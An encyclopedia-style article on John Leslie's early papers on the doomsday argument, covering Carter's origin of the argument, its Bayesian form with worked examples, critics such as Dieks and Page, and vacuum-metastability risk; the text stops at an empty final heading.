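# John Leslie's early papers on the doomsday argument, 1989 to 1994

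## Carter's unpublished argument and how Leslie took it up

The doomsday argument is probabilistic reasoning about how long the human race will last. It starts from a person's birth rank, which is their position in the order in which all humans, past and future, are born. About 60 billion people have lived so far. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, a rank of about 60 billion is unremarkable, because population has grown so fast that a good share of everyone ever born is alive today. If humanity settles the galaxy, the same rank puts us among the very earliest humans. On this reasoning, our rank is evidence for the shorter history, and each of us should raise our estimate of the chance that humanity ends soon.

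The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it himself. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, set it out in a series of papers beginning in 1989. Nick Bostrom (2002), in the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, credits Leslie with the first clear statement in print. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography on the far future of the universe, Ćirković calls Leslie's paper of May 1989 the first exposition. Most later philosophical writing on the argument starts from Leslie's wording.

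### The anthropic principle

Carter came to the argument through the anthropic principle, which he named in a 1974 paper. The principle is that observers can find themselves only in times, places and universes that permit observers. According to Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, Carter was a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge when a textbook by the cosmologist Hermann Bondi started him thinking about a puzzle of Paul Dirac's. A paper by the physicist Robert Dicke then advanced his thinking.

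Dirac had noticed that certain enormous ratios in physics are roughly equal, although some of them depend on the age of the universe. He supposed that they must always be equal, which would require gravity to weaken as the universe ages. Dicke explained the agreement differently, and Leslie retells his explanation, with dates, in *Anthropic Prediction*. Before the universe was about a hundred million years old, there were no steady sun-like stars with carbon-bearing planets, since the carbon has to come from earlier stars. After about a million million years, virtually no sun-like star will still be shining. Anyone who measures the ratios does so between those dates, when they roughly agree even if gravity never changes. Dirac had overlooked an observational selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because some situations contain no observers. Carter (2007), in *Objective and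 subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, points out that the rapid weakening of gravity Dirac predicted does not occur.

Leslie prefers to state the principle as the tautology that every observer inhabits an observer-permitting time, place and universe. This is too weak to support the doomsday argument. It rules out times with no observers, but a person with our birth rank could exist whether humanity is about to end or will last another million years. The argument also needs a claim about where one should expect to be among all the places an observer could be.

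Carter builds that claim into the principle itself. In his 2004 talk, *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, he spreads the prior probability of "our own situation" evenly over all observers comparable with ourselves. Leslie reaches much the same conclusion through an odd case. Black holes emit particles at random, so in principle one might emit Charles Darwin, and a gigantic universe might contain a few observers who came into being that way soon after the Big Bang. Nobody should expect to be one of them, because nearly all observers are elsewhere. Applied to human history, this becomes the sampling premise that you may reason as if your birth rank were a random draw from the ranks of all humans who will ever live.

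A person can reject the premise by giving no prior probability to any situation except the one they have already found themselves in. Carter calls this policy the "autocentric principle". Someone who adopts it learns nothing from their birth rank. Carter grants that the policy is logically admissible, but he objects that it is sterile and draws an artificial line between oneself and other people who are plainly comparable.

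### Bayes's rule

The other ingredient is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ is evidence. The prior probability $P(H)$ is the probability you give the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior probability $P(H\mid E)$ is the probability you give it afterwards. The likelihood $P(E\mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The denominator $P(E)$ is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

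Now let the hypothesis be that $N$ humans will ever live, and let the evidence be that your birth rank is $n$. By the sampling premise all $N$ ranks are equally likely, so the likelihood is $1/N$ for every $N$ at least as large as $n$, and zero for any smaller $N$. The posterior is then

$$P(N\mid n)\;\propto\;\frac{P(N)}{N}\qquad (N\ge n).$$

*Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994) derives the result in this form but disputes its importance. The result reduces the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it predicts. With only two possible totals, $N_1$ and a larger $N_2$, the odds on the smaller one rise by the factor $N_2/N_1$. That factor can be very large when the alternative to early extinction is a galaxy full of people. The formula does not determine the prior probability $P(N)$, which the user must supply.

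### The lecture, the rumour and the letter

Carter presented the doomsday argument in a 1983 lecture that was mainly about the evolution of intelligent life. In the printed version, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter 1983), he asked why intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, when the sun burns steadily for roughly ten billion. There is no obvious reason for these times to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on stellar physics. If intelligence usually evolved fast, we should expect to find ourselves near a young star. If it usually needs far longer than any star lasts, it appears only in rare lucky cases, and in most of those it arrives after much of the star's life has passed, which is what we see. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

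As Leslie stresses, the future of humankind is a separate matter, but the reasoning is of the same type because it also concerns where an observer should expect to be. Carter left this argument out of the printed text of his paper. The journal's readers got only his remark, on the last page of the appended discussion, that one might use the anthropic principle to discuss "something like a man made ecological disaster".

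Bostrom reports that Leslie had heard rumours of Carter's discovery from Frank Tipler, the physicist who wrote *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) with John Barrow. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes Leslie's description of himself as "working only from rumours about how Carter was running it". Leslie told Kopf and colleagues that Tipler also supplied the argument's name. Carter had a point when he objected to the "doom" in it. The argument concerns how many people are still to be born, and a small number of future births is compatible with a sudden catastrophe or, as Carter observed in 2007, with a gentle and controlled decline in population. Leslie also allows that the human race might shrink to a tiny size and stay there.

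In a letter to Leslie, Carter confirmed that Leslie's Bayesian reconstruction of the argument represented Carter's own reasoning. The evidence for the letter is Leslie's report in *Anthropic Prediction*, but Carter's later writings support it. In his 2004 talk, Carter described the thesis as "developed particularly by Leslie" and defended it as a fairly obvious consequence of the anthropic principle.

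*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* disagrees on one detail. It finds that Carter's examples in the 1983 paper apply Bayes's rule only to rival theories, such as the theory that life is common and the theory that it is rare, whereas Leslie applies the rule directly to rival outcomes, an early end and a late one. On the stricter usage, your birth rank would first change your estimate of the true chance that a species like ours dies out early, and only through that your estimate of our own prospects. This still makes an early end seem more likely, but by less than in Leslie's version. A letter approving Leslie's Bayesianism in general terms may not have settled this question, and Carter quite possibly never considered it.

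### What Leslie made of it

Leslie had spent most of the 1980s on a related problem, why the universe looks fine-tuned for life. Physicists had noticed that slight changes in the strengths of the basic forces, or in the masses of particles, would apparently have made life impossible. If the strong nuclear force were perhaps two per cent stronger, for example, either protons would not form or stars like the sun would burn up enormously faster. Leslie argued from 1982 onwards that this needs an explanation, and that there are two good candidates. There may be very many universes with differing properties, in which case we are naturally in one that permits life, or a God or some more abstract creative principle may be responsible. He compared the situation to a bullet hitting a lone fly on an otherwise empty stretch of wall, which suggests either a marksman or a great many bullets. His book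 *Universes* (1989) collects this work and mentions the doomsday argument on page 214.

The rumour probably interested Leslie because of a rule he used in cosmology. If a theory makes one observable value far more likely than another, and you then observe the second, you should have less confidence in the theory. A theory on which humanity spreads through the galaxy makes it overwhelmingly likely that a given human lives late in human history, but you observe that you live early. Leslie presents the doomsday argument as the same inference, with dates in place of physical constants.

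His papers on the subject up to 1994, several of them short, appeared in a strange assortment of places:

- 1989: "Risking the World's End", *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*; *Interchange* reprinted it in 1990.
- 1990: "Is the End of the World Nigh?", *The Philosophical Quarterly*.
- 1992: "Doomsday Revisited", *The Philosophical Quarterly*.
- 1992: "Time and the Anthropic Principle", *Mind*, which Leslie had read to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Leningrad in November 1990.
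- 1992: "The Doomsday Argument", *The Mathematical Intelligencer*.
- 1992: "Bayes, Urns and Doomsday", *Interchange*.
- 1993: "Doom and Probabilities", *Mind*.
- 1993: a further three-page piece in *The Mathematical Intelligencer*.
- 1994: "Testing the Doomsday Argument", *Journal of Applied Philosophy*.
- 1994: "Anthropic Prediction", *Philosophia*, a survey of anthropic reasoning whose fifth part is about the future of humankind.

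From 1992, Leslie devoted much of his writing on the doomsday argument to answering critics, chiefly Dennis Dieks and William Eckhardt. Dieks held that a person is more likely to be born at all if more humans ever live. Eckhardt denied that a person's birth rank is like a random draw.

### Nielsen and Gott

Two physicists published their own versions of the doomsday argument in these years. Holger Bech Nielsen's appeared in 1989, in six pages of a long article on particle physics in *Acta Physica Polonica*. Kopf and colleagues count it as an independent discovery. Bostrom is less sure, since Nielsen too may have learned something of the argument from Tipler.

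Leslie complained that Nielsen seemed not to recognise that the argument yields "only a Bayesian shift" in an existing estimate. He had found a similar mistake in Barrow and Tipler's work. They had calculated from the number of improbable steps leading to human intelligence that the biosphere probably has no more than 41,000 years left. Leslie thought a Bayesian calculation was appropriate there, but that it should have started from a prior estimate of how stable the Earth's climate is. Barrow and Tipler discussed computer simulations of the climate only after the calculation, too late for the simulations to affect the result.

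The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III published a version in *Nature* in May 1993 that looks very different. Suppose you come across something that has lasted a time $t$ so far, and there is nothing special about the moment at which you see it. That moment is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's total duration. With 95 per cent probability it falls in the middle 95 per cent, so between one fortieth and thirty-nine fortieths of the duration has already passed, and the time remaining is between $t/39$ and $39t$. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) presents these figures alongside the Carter–Leslie form. Bostrom applies the rule to births instead of years, since population has not been constant, and gets between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people still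 to come.

Gott's favourite illustration was the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was about eight years old. The 50 per cent interval for its remaining life ran from a third of its age to three times its age, or from just under three years to 24. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

Gott makes forecasts like this without mentioning a prior. When critics pointed this out in *Nature* in 1994, he replied that he had been assuming a "vague" one, which in the notation above amounts to $P(N)\propto 1/N$. The posterior then falls off as $1/N^2$, and the probability that the total exceeds $Z$ is $n/Z$, which is Gott's rule. One can defend this prior for someone who knows only that $N$ is positive, but everyone knows more than that about the human race. Bostrom imagines a terrorist with a truckload of explosives who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. It would be absurd for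 the terrorist to estimate the monument's future from its age.

Leslie's version includes the explosives in the prior, along with everything else one knows about the risks, and then uses the birth rank to shift the result. It therefore gives no forecast without a prior, and the forecast depends heavily on which prior is chosen. Kopf and colleagues worked through the case where $P(N)$ is proportional to $N^{-s}$ up to some enormous maximum. If $s$ is above 2, large totals are so improbable from the start that one should expect an early end without considering birth ranks. If $s$ is below 1, the expected number of humans remains vast even after the shift. The doomsday argument turns the expectation of a very long human future into the expectation of a short one only when $s$ is between 1 and 2.

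## The argument in the papers of 1989 and 1990

Leslie's first two papers on the argument, "Risking the World's End" (1989) and "Is the End of the World Nigh?" (1990), are six and eight pages long. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes the 1990 version of the argument as a shift of probability towards theories on which our species ends earlier, given the assumption that we are typical members of it. In *Anthropic Prediction*, apparently written by 1992, Leslie condensed the case into a few pages with two worked examples and referred readers to his earlier work for most of his answers to objections.

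### The premises

The condensed version gives figures for both a short human history and a long one. Roughly 10 per cent of all humans born so far are alive today, so our position is fairly ordinary if the race ends soon. If it flourishes for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, Leslie suggests, we could be among the first 0.01 per cent of all humans, or even the first 0.00001 per cent.

Hardly anyone disputes this much. The sampling premise is more contentious, and Leslie states it as a rule about expectation: a human should not expect to be among the earliest 0.1 per cent of all humans. The exact form is that if $N$ humans will ever live, and $n$ is your birth rank, then for any fraction $f$ (with $fN$ a whole number)

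$$P(n\le fN\mid N)=f.$$

This has to hold for every $N$, which amounts to giving each of the $N$ ranks the same likelihood, $1/N$. The rule governs how someone who already counts as one of the $N$ humans should spread their expectations over the ranks. It does not imply that any process assigned birth dates, and it gives no probability to your being born at all. Kopf and colleagues point out that it is also weaker than the claim that you are a random human, because only your birth rank has to be random, not your other characteristics. Bostrom later named the general principle the Self-Sampling Assumption.

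Leslie applies the same rule to whole civilisations. If the universe will contain many technological civilisations of about our size over its history, we should not expect ours to be among the earliest 0.1 per cent. He takes our failure to detect any others as a sign that there will only ever be a few, or that they usually destroy themselves too quickly for anyone to notice.

Finally, the argument uses a prior probability for each possible future and Bayes's rule. Leslie concludes that there are "some grounds" for predicting that humanity will not continue at its present size for many more centuries, and stronger grounds for predicting that it will not colonise its entire galaxy.

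### The hat and the year 2100

A hat contains either ten names or a thousand, and one of them is yours. Before the draw, you give a probability of 2 per cent to ten names and 98 per cent to a thousand. Your name then comes out among the first three. The chance of that was 3/10 if the hat held ten names and 3/1000 if it held a thousand, so

$$P(\text{ten}\mid\text{early})=\frac{0.02\times\frac{3}{10}}{0.02\times\frac{3}{10}+0.98\times\frac{3}{1000}}=\frac{0.00600}{0.00894}\approx 67\%.$$

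Some names had to be drawn from the hat early however many it held, just as some humans had to be born early however long the human race lasts. But if yours is drawn early, you still have reason to suspect that few names remain.

For humankind, Leslie simplifies to two futures: the race ends by 2100, or it lasts many more centuries. He sets the chance of finding yourself in the 1990s at 10 per cent for the short-lived race and 0.1 per cent for the long-lived one, and remarks that the second figure could be far too high. With a prior of 1 per cent for an end by 2100,

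$$P(\text{end by 2100}\mid\text{1990s})=\frac{0.01\times 0.10}{0.01\times 0.10+0.99\times 0.001}=\frac{0.00100}{0.00199}\approx 50.3\%.$$

In both examples the evidence is a hundred times more likely if the smaller total is correct, and only the priors differ. The second answer is close to a half because prior odds of 1 to 99 almost exactly offset the factor of 100. Other priors give very different answers. In the table below, the second column uses Leslie's prior of 0.1 per cent, and the last two columns use his figures for much larger human populations.

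| Prior for an end by 2100 | Posterior, if we would be in the first 0.1% of a long-lived race | First 0.01% | First 0.00001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 91.0% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 98.1% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 99.1% | over 99.99% |

Someone who gives early human extinction a prior probability of one in ten thousand and accepts Leslie's likelihoods ends up with a probability of 1 per cent, which is still low. But if the alternative to early extinction is a galaxy full of people, the prior has almost no effect on the result.

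The likelihoods are also uncertain. Kopf and colleagues put the share of all humans who are alive today at between 5 and 10 per cent. If the share is 5 per cent for a short-lived race, a prior probability of 1 per cent that the race will be short-lived rises only to about 34 per cent.

A bigger weakness is that the calculation allows only two futures. Suppose you keep the 1 per cent for an end by 2100 and divide the rest equally between Leslie's long-lived race and one of middling length, with 1 per cent of its members in the 1990s. The probability of an end by 2100 then rises to 15.5 per cent instead of 50. The middling future gets 76.8 per cent, and the long one drops from 49.5 to 7.7. So the argument is much stronger against a vast future than for an end in this century or the next, which fits the stronger and weaker versions of Leslie's conclusion.

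The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the priors in the usual presentation, on which an early and a late end are about equally probable. He argues that past growth tends to continue, so humanity's growth so far favours futures with many more people. He concedes that we also know the growth will stop, and that it is hard to judge what all this information implies when combined. Leslie could accept this objection, because it concerns the prior, which he leaves to whoever uses the argument.

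Leslie's own estimates were more cautious than his example. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) reported that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, and had raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument. A factor of 100 would have raised it to 84 per cent. His increase corresponds to a factor of about 13, presumably because he doubted how far the argument applies if the future is not yet settled.

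### The quick objections

In *Anthropic Prediction*, Leslie lists half a dozen objections in a single sentence and says that they all fail. Mark Greenberg, a later critic of the argument, agreed in *Apocalypse Not Just Now* (London Review of Books, 1999) that people's first objections tend not to survive scrutiny. Most of the objections on Leslie's list do fail, but the one about the hat is stronger than he allowed, and so is one about a second human race, which he answers separately.

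One objection to the argument is that everyone is unusual in some way and any particular birth rank is wildly improbable, so ours is not evidence of anything. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, correctly answers that improbable evidence shifts a probability only if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. If 100 billion humans will ever live, the chance of having exactly our rank is one in 100 billion, and if 100 trillion will live, it is one in 100 trillion. The first chance is a thousand times the second. An unusual fingerprint is equally improbable however long humanity lasts, so it does not favor either hypothesis.

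It is harder to say what is wrong with the thought that we already know we live in the 1990s, and would be just as certain of it whatever we believed about the future. Bostrom answers with a thought experiment that he credits to Leslie's 1996 book. You are in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank. Either few people will ever live (FEW) or many will (MANY). If you learned that your rank was higher than the total in FEW, you would know for certain that MANY was true. So if you learn instead that your rank is low enough to fit both (call this $e$), your confidence in FEW has to rise. Since $e$ is certain if FEW is true,

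$$P(\text{FEW}\mid e)=\frac{P(\text{FEW})}{P(e)},$$

which is larger than $P(\text{FEW})$ whenever $P(e)$ is less than one. Outside the chamber you never lacked the information, but Bostrom says that what counts is whether you have taken it fully into account, and most people who think about humanity's prospects have not.

This answers the simple form of the objection, because a fact can be evidence even when we are sure of it. It will not persuade someone who denies that they could ever have doubted their rank, since for them $P(e)$ is exactly one. The chamber also does not determine the size of the shift, which still depends on the sampling premise.

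A related complaint is that our genes are of kinds common only around the 1990s. Kopf and colleagues similarly note that anyone reading their paper knows English, and so could hardly have been the first human. They report Leslie's reply, from his 1992 paper in *Mind*, that one should identify the observer by characteristics that do not vary with birth order. They find this plausible, and perhaps necessary for any anthropic reasoning. A more direct answer is that people with 1990s genes make up a far smaller share of the human race if it lasts for a million years than if it ends by 2100. Someone who reasons from their genes gets the same shift in probability as someone who reasons from the date, only one step earlier.

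The next objection is that Stone Age people could have used the argument to conclude, wrongly, that humanity would soon vanish. Leslie remarks that they did not face our pollution crisis. He is right that their prior for an early end should have been lower than ours, but this can't be the whole answer, because their very low birth ranks would also have shifted that probability much more. A better reply is that good probabilistic reasoning misleads some of the people who use it. If every human who ever lives bets on not being among the first 0.1 per cent, 99.9 per cent of them win. The Stone Age bettors are among the losers, but that gives no one else a reason to refuse the bet.

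The fact that future humans cannot yet observe their positions matters even less, provided that a definite number of them will exist. Our share of the total is the same whether the others are alive now or will live later. Leslie grants that the comparison with a hat is less secure in a radically indeterministic world, where there may not yet be such a number.

Leslie takes the most care over a case in which a gigantic universe contains two human races. One ends in 2100 and the other lasts immensely longer, but both have equally many people before 2100. Knowing that you live before 2100 therefore doesn't make you more likely to be in one race than the other. Leslie counters that a human in such a universe could expect to live after 2100, in the long-lived race. If that race has a thousand times as many members in total as the short-lived one, for example, only about 0.2 per cent of all humans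 live before 2100. The fact that you do suggests that the universe is not like that.

This reply works against anyone who offers the two races as a mere possibility, but not if we have independent grounds for thinking that both exist, because the even odds then stand. Bostrom shows the same limitation with a universe that contains a thousand people plus either one more or ten more, depending on a coin toss. Suppose you learn that you are the first person the toss produced. The chance of being that particular person is 1 in 1,001 if the toss added one and 1 in 1,010 if it added ten, so you have learned almost nothing about how the coin fell. Bostrom concludes that the simple form of the doomsday argument is incorrect unless we can be sure that there are no extraterrestrials. Leslie's reply therefore saves the argument only if humans are more or less alone.

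The remaining objection is that nobody drew your birth date from a hat. Leslie dismisses it in one line, which does not settle the matter. The sampling premise needs no literal lottery, since it concerns what you should expect, but it is fair to ask whether a birth is enough like a draw to justify those expectations, and critics have kept returning to that question. *Do Doomsday's Proponents Think We Were Born Yesterday?* (2001) says the argument depends on a similarity between being born and having one's name come out of an urn, and rejects that similarity.

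### The danger in the vacuum

Since the argument only revises an existing estimate, Leslie has to say what might kill everyone. *Anthropic Prediction* mentions nuclear war, pollution, deadly viruses and the destabilising of the Earth's climate. Leslie thinks one might expect the first three to leave survivors who would build up a huge population again, in which case these disasters would hardly reduce the number of humans still to be born. He gives most of his attention to another danger, vacuum metastability.

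Empty space contains fields, which have some value at every point. In a "true vacuum" these fields are at their lowest possible energy. We may instead live in a "false vacuum", where one field is stuck at a higher energy behind a barrier, like a ball in a hollow partway down a hillside. A violent enough jolt, perhaps from a high-energy experiment, could push the field over the barrier in one tiny region. A bubble of true vacuum would then expand at close to the speed of light, changing the constants of nature and destroying every proton it reached. Leslie cites calculations that gravitational collapse would follow within microseconds.

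Physicists took the idea seriously. Leslie reports that, under the standard model of particle physics, our vacuum is metastable if the mass of the top quark exceeds 95 GeV (a proton is about 1 GeV) plus six-tenths of the mass of the Higgs boson. Experiments at the time suggested a mass of between 130 and 160 GeV for the top quark and perhaps under 50 GeV for the Higgs boson, so the top quark would be above the threshold, which would be under 125 GeV. Physicists have since measured the masses at about 173 and 125 GeV. By the same rule the threshold is now 170 GeV, and the top quark is still slightly above it, so the vacuum would still be metastable.

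In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees published in *Nature* what Ćirković lists as the first paper to raise the possibility that an experiment might trigger the change. They argued that our experiments should be safe, because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another for billions of years at energies far above anything humans could foreseeably reach, and we are still here.

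In reply, Leslie doubts that the energies will stay out of reach, and cites the physicists Leon Lederman and David Schramm, who thought that "something radically different from present technology" might attain them before 2100. He adds that energy may not be all that matters. A bubble that starts too small shrinks away, but an accelerator produces so many collisions close together that further particles might arrive in time to help it grow.

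His most interesting reply uses an observational selection effect. Hut and Rees needed to know how many violent collisions had taken place in our past light cone, the region from which a bubble could have reached us by now. All the estimates treated this region as typical. But if a disastrous collision had happened there, nobody would be here to make an estimate. We would find a disaster-free past even if most regions of that size had contained many disasters, so our survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Leslie also suggests this might be why we see no other civilisations. Perhaps almost all of them perform the fatal experiment, and no observer can exist anywhere that light from their last days has reached.

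The selection effect is real, and others have since developed it. In a 2010 paper listed in the *Preprint archive* on Bostrom's anthropic-principle website, Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom call it the "anthropic shadow" and warn that we may underestimate any kind of catastrophe that lies within it. But Leslie overstates its force against Hut and Rees, as his own style of reasoning shows. If cosmic rays often destroyed large regions of space, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a bubble arrived. We live nearly 14 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet much younger than many others. This is some evidence, not based on our survival alone, that natural collisions rarely cause such destruction.

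Carter wrote to Leslie that the danger from the vacuum was interesting, but that given "all the other more obvious dangers" he could not say it added much to his alarm. Leslie answered that clever people can dismiss the obvious dangers by arguing that not even all-out nuclear war would kill everyone. He thought it far harder to dismiss a disaster that would leave no survivors, in an area of physics that nobody understands well.

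Both had a point. Taking birth rank into account multiplies the odds of every route to the same early end by the same factor, so it cannot make the vacuum a bigger worry relative to the other dangers. If the 1 per cent prior in the 2100 example consists of 0.9 per cent for the obvious dangers and 0.1 per cent for the vacuum, the posteriors are about 45 and 5 per cent, and the ratio is still nine to one. Carter could therefore keep his ranking of the dangers, but a 5 per cent risk from the vacuum was too large to ignore, even if a 0.1 per cent risk was not.

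Precautions are still worthwhile. Leslie says that the argument is sensitive to new evidence of efforts to reduce risk. By Bayes's rule, anything that divides the prior odds of an early end by ten also divides the posterior odds by ten. In the 2100 example, cutting the prior from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent brings the posterior down from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. Leslie also insists that determinism is not fatalism. Even if the length of human history is already fixed, what people do to prolong it may be part of what fixes it. In the vacuum case, scientists control the risk themselves, and he wants them to keep the energies of their experiments well below those estimated for cosmic-ray collisions.

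## Does a larger humanity make your own birth more likely? Dieks and Page against Leslie, 1992 to 1994

Leslie's argument does not assign a probability to a person's being born at all. Dennis Dieks, a Dutch philosopher of physics, objected that a person is more likely to be born if humanity is larger, which offsets the unlikelihood of being born early in it.

The exchange began in 1992, when *The Philosophical Quarterly* published Dieks's "Doomsday, Or: The Dangers of Statistics". Leslie answered in the same issue with "Doomsday Revisited". In 1993 *The Mathematical Intelligencer* printed a letter from Dieks, followed by a short piece by Leslie.

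### More people, more chances

Suppose a short human history would contain 200 billion people and a long one 200 trillion. If the long history is the real one, you had a thousand times as many chances of existing. By Bayes's rule, your existence therefore favours the long history by a factor of a thousand. You then take into account that your birth rank is about 60 billion. Any particular rank is a thousand times less likely in the long history, so your rank favours the short one by the same factor. The two shifts cancel, leaving the estimate you had before you considered your existence or your rank.

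Later writers trace this objection to Dieks's 1992 article. In his notes to the *Preprint archive*, Bostrom says that Dieks was probably the first to have the idea, but he finds the article's account of it rather unclear and notes that Dieks did not work out there that the two shifts cancel exactly.

Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, also credits Dieks with a closely related point about populations that really exist, as in Leslie's case of the two human races. If you know that the universe contains equally many small and large civilisations, your low birth rank only cancels the higher chance of belonging to a large one, so your ordinary estimate of the dangers doesn't change.

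The objection to Leslie applies the same reasoning to possible histories, only one of which will ever be real. The two sides have disagreed ever since about whether this is legitimate.

Bostrom finds the beginnings of another objection in Dieks's article. Anyone can make the expected end of humanity as remote as they like by adding ever larger possible totals of humans to the list and treating them all as equally probable. Bostrom replies that people could have dismissed the danger of the Cuban missile crisis in the same way. The prior has to come from evidence about actual threats, and listing more possible futures adds none.

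### Leslie's reply

Leslie replied to the main objection in "Time and the Anthropic Principle" (*Mind*, 1992), in a passage that Kopf and colleagues quote at length. In an ordinary lottery, he argued, people without tickets exist as well as people with them, so someone who finds that they hold a ticket can suspect that many were handed out. Birth is different, because nobody existed beforehand, waiting to see whether they would be born. Leslie thought it wrong to picture ourselves as former "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose hopes would have been greater if there were to be more bodies.

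A thought experiment that Bostrom discussed in 1996, with Leslie in mind, makes Leslie's position easier to see. God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or one person if it lands tails. You find yourself alive and cannot see anyone else. Leslie holds that you should give heads and tails equal probability, since you could not have found yourself anything other than alive. But if God tosses the coin many times, he agrees that you are about ten times as likely to have come from a heads toss, because both groups then contain real people and most of them are in the heads group. After a single toss only one group exists, and you could not have found yourself among the merely possible people in the other.

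Leslie also denied that having more observers makes you more likely to be an observer instead of, say, an unconscious collection of atoms. He left unconscious things out of any calculation about what observers should expect, because they observe nothing. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Doomsday Example*, Robin Hanson objected that a prior over possible universes should not depend on whether a given set of atoms forms an observer. Bostrom pointed out that Hanson didn't need this objection, since one can restrict the calculation to observers and still count a hypothesis as more probable because it implies more of them.

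So the reply about souls removes one reason for weighting histories by population, but it does not show that the weighting is wrong, because someone may treat their own existence as evidence for a larger humanity without believing that they were once a soul waiting to be born.

### The calculation of 1994

Don Page, a physicist at the University of Alberta, worked out the cancellation with Tomáš Kopf and Pavel Krtouš in a paper dated July 1994. They distinguish the prior probability $P_0(N)$ that human history contains $N$ people, whether or not you are among them, from the prior probability $P(N)$ that you are in a history of $N$ people. Leslie's calculation starts from $P(N)$.

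Their Assumption 1 is the sampling premise, which makes the likelihood of birth rank $n$ equal to $1/N$. Assumption 2 connects the two priors by weighting each history by its population:

$$P(N)=\frac{N\,P_0(N)}{E_0},\qquad E_0=\sum_{m\ge 1} m\,P_0(m).$$

Here $E_0$ is the expected number of people in a human history, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To get the joint probability that history contains $N$ people and that you are the $n$th, multiply $P(N)$ by the likelihood of your rank:

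$$P(N,n)=\frac{N\,P_0(N)}{E_0}\times\frac{1}{N}=\frac{P_0(N)}{E_0}\qquad (N\ge n).$$

The factors of $N$ have gone. Dividing by the total probability of having rank $n$ gives

$$P(N\mid n)=\frac{P_0(N)}{\sum_{m\ge n}P_0(m)}\qquad (N\ge n).$$

Your birth rank rules out every total smaller than $n$, and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of the totals exactly as they were.

If a short history has a prior probability of 1 per cent and the alternative is a long history with 100 times as many people, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Assumption 2 multiplies the long history's side by 100, so the odds become 1 to 9,900 and the short history's probability falls to about 0.01 per cent. Your birth rank is 100 times as likely in the short history, which brings the odds back to 1 to 99. Leslie applies only the factor for birth rank, which is how he got from the same prior to just over 50 per cent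 in his example about the year 2100.

Page and his colleagues illustrate this with two roads that run north to south, one with few houses and one with many. Say there are 10 houses on one and 1,000 on the other. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, the probability that it is on the road with 1,000 is about 99 per cent. If you then learn that it is the fifth from the north end, the probability drops to 50 per cent, because each road has one fifth house. Someone who began by treating the two roads as equally probable, and made neither adjustment, would also arrive at 50 per cent.

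They also reach the result from a weaker Assumption 3, that the length of history and your position in it are independent except that $n$ cannot exceed $N$. This seems harder for Leslie to answer, because it doesn't rely on extra chances of being born. Whether your parents had a child in a particular year does not depend on how many people are born thousands of years later. But they admit that even this assumption is unrealistic once the observer has particular characteristics. Someone who knows about nuclear weapons, for example, is more likely to live near rank 100 billion than near rank one, and may also live close to the end of history because of those weapons.

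Page and his colleagues call the doomsday argument "inconclusive" and say they cannot claim to have proved it "absolutely wrong". A person whose prior is $P(N)$, the probability of being in a history of a given length, does have to correct it for birth rank. They think $P_0(N)$ is the more natural starting point, since a theory of human history would supply it directly. But when they found that Leslie had already considered and rejected their objection, they set the choice between the priors aside as a separate problem. That was a large concession, because Leslie disputed Assumption 2 and not the algebra, and they defend that assumption mainly by its simplicity. They also do not predict a long human future, since disease, overpopulation and weapons might justify a gloomy $P_0(N)$ even if birth ranks are ignored. Carter, Leslie and Gott all sent them lengthy replies, but neither side persuaded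 the other.

### Dieks's later version

In *The Probability of Doom*, Dieks (2001) makes a clearer and somewhat different case. He calls the argument "formally valid, but ineffective". He accepts the mathematics, but says that it only relates prior probabilities to posterior ones and does not determine the value of either, so it does not show that early extinction is more probable than people ordinarily think.

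Leslie too claims only a shift in an existing estimate, so the disagreement is about whether our ordinary estimates already include that shift. Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, argues that they already reflect our place in history, because we rely on our knowledge that we live now whenever we use scientific probabilities to make predictions. On this view, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and then adjusts it for birth rank counts the same information twice.

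This is partly right, because nobody estimates the danger of nuclear war without knowing what century it is. But that knowledge enters the estimate as information about weapons and governments, so the estimate may not also allow for how unusual our birth rank would be in a long history. If 1 per cent is the right probability for the short history after applying a factor of 100 in its favour, the odds on it before that factor must have been 1 to 9,900. Dieks therefore needs a reason to start with such low odds, and weighting by population gives exactly those odds.

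For this reason Bostrom calls Dieks a "closet supporter" of the weighting, but expects him to deny it vigorously. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, reads the 2001 paper the same way, although he notes that Dieks has strong reservations about the assumption.

### The self-indication assumption

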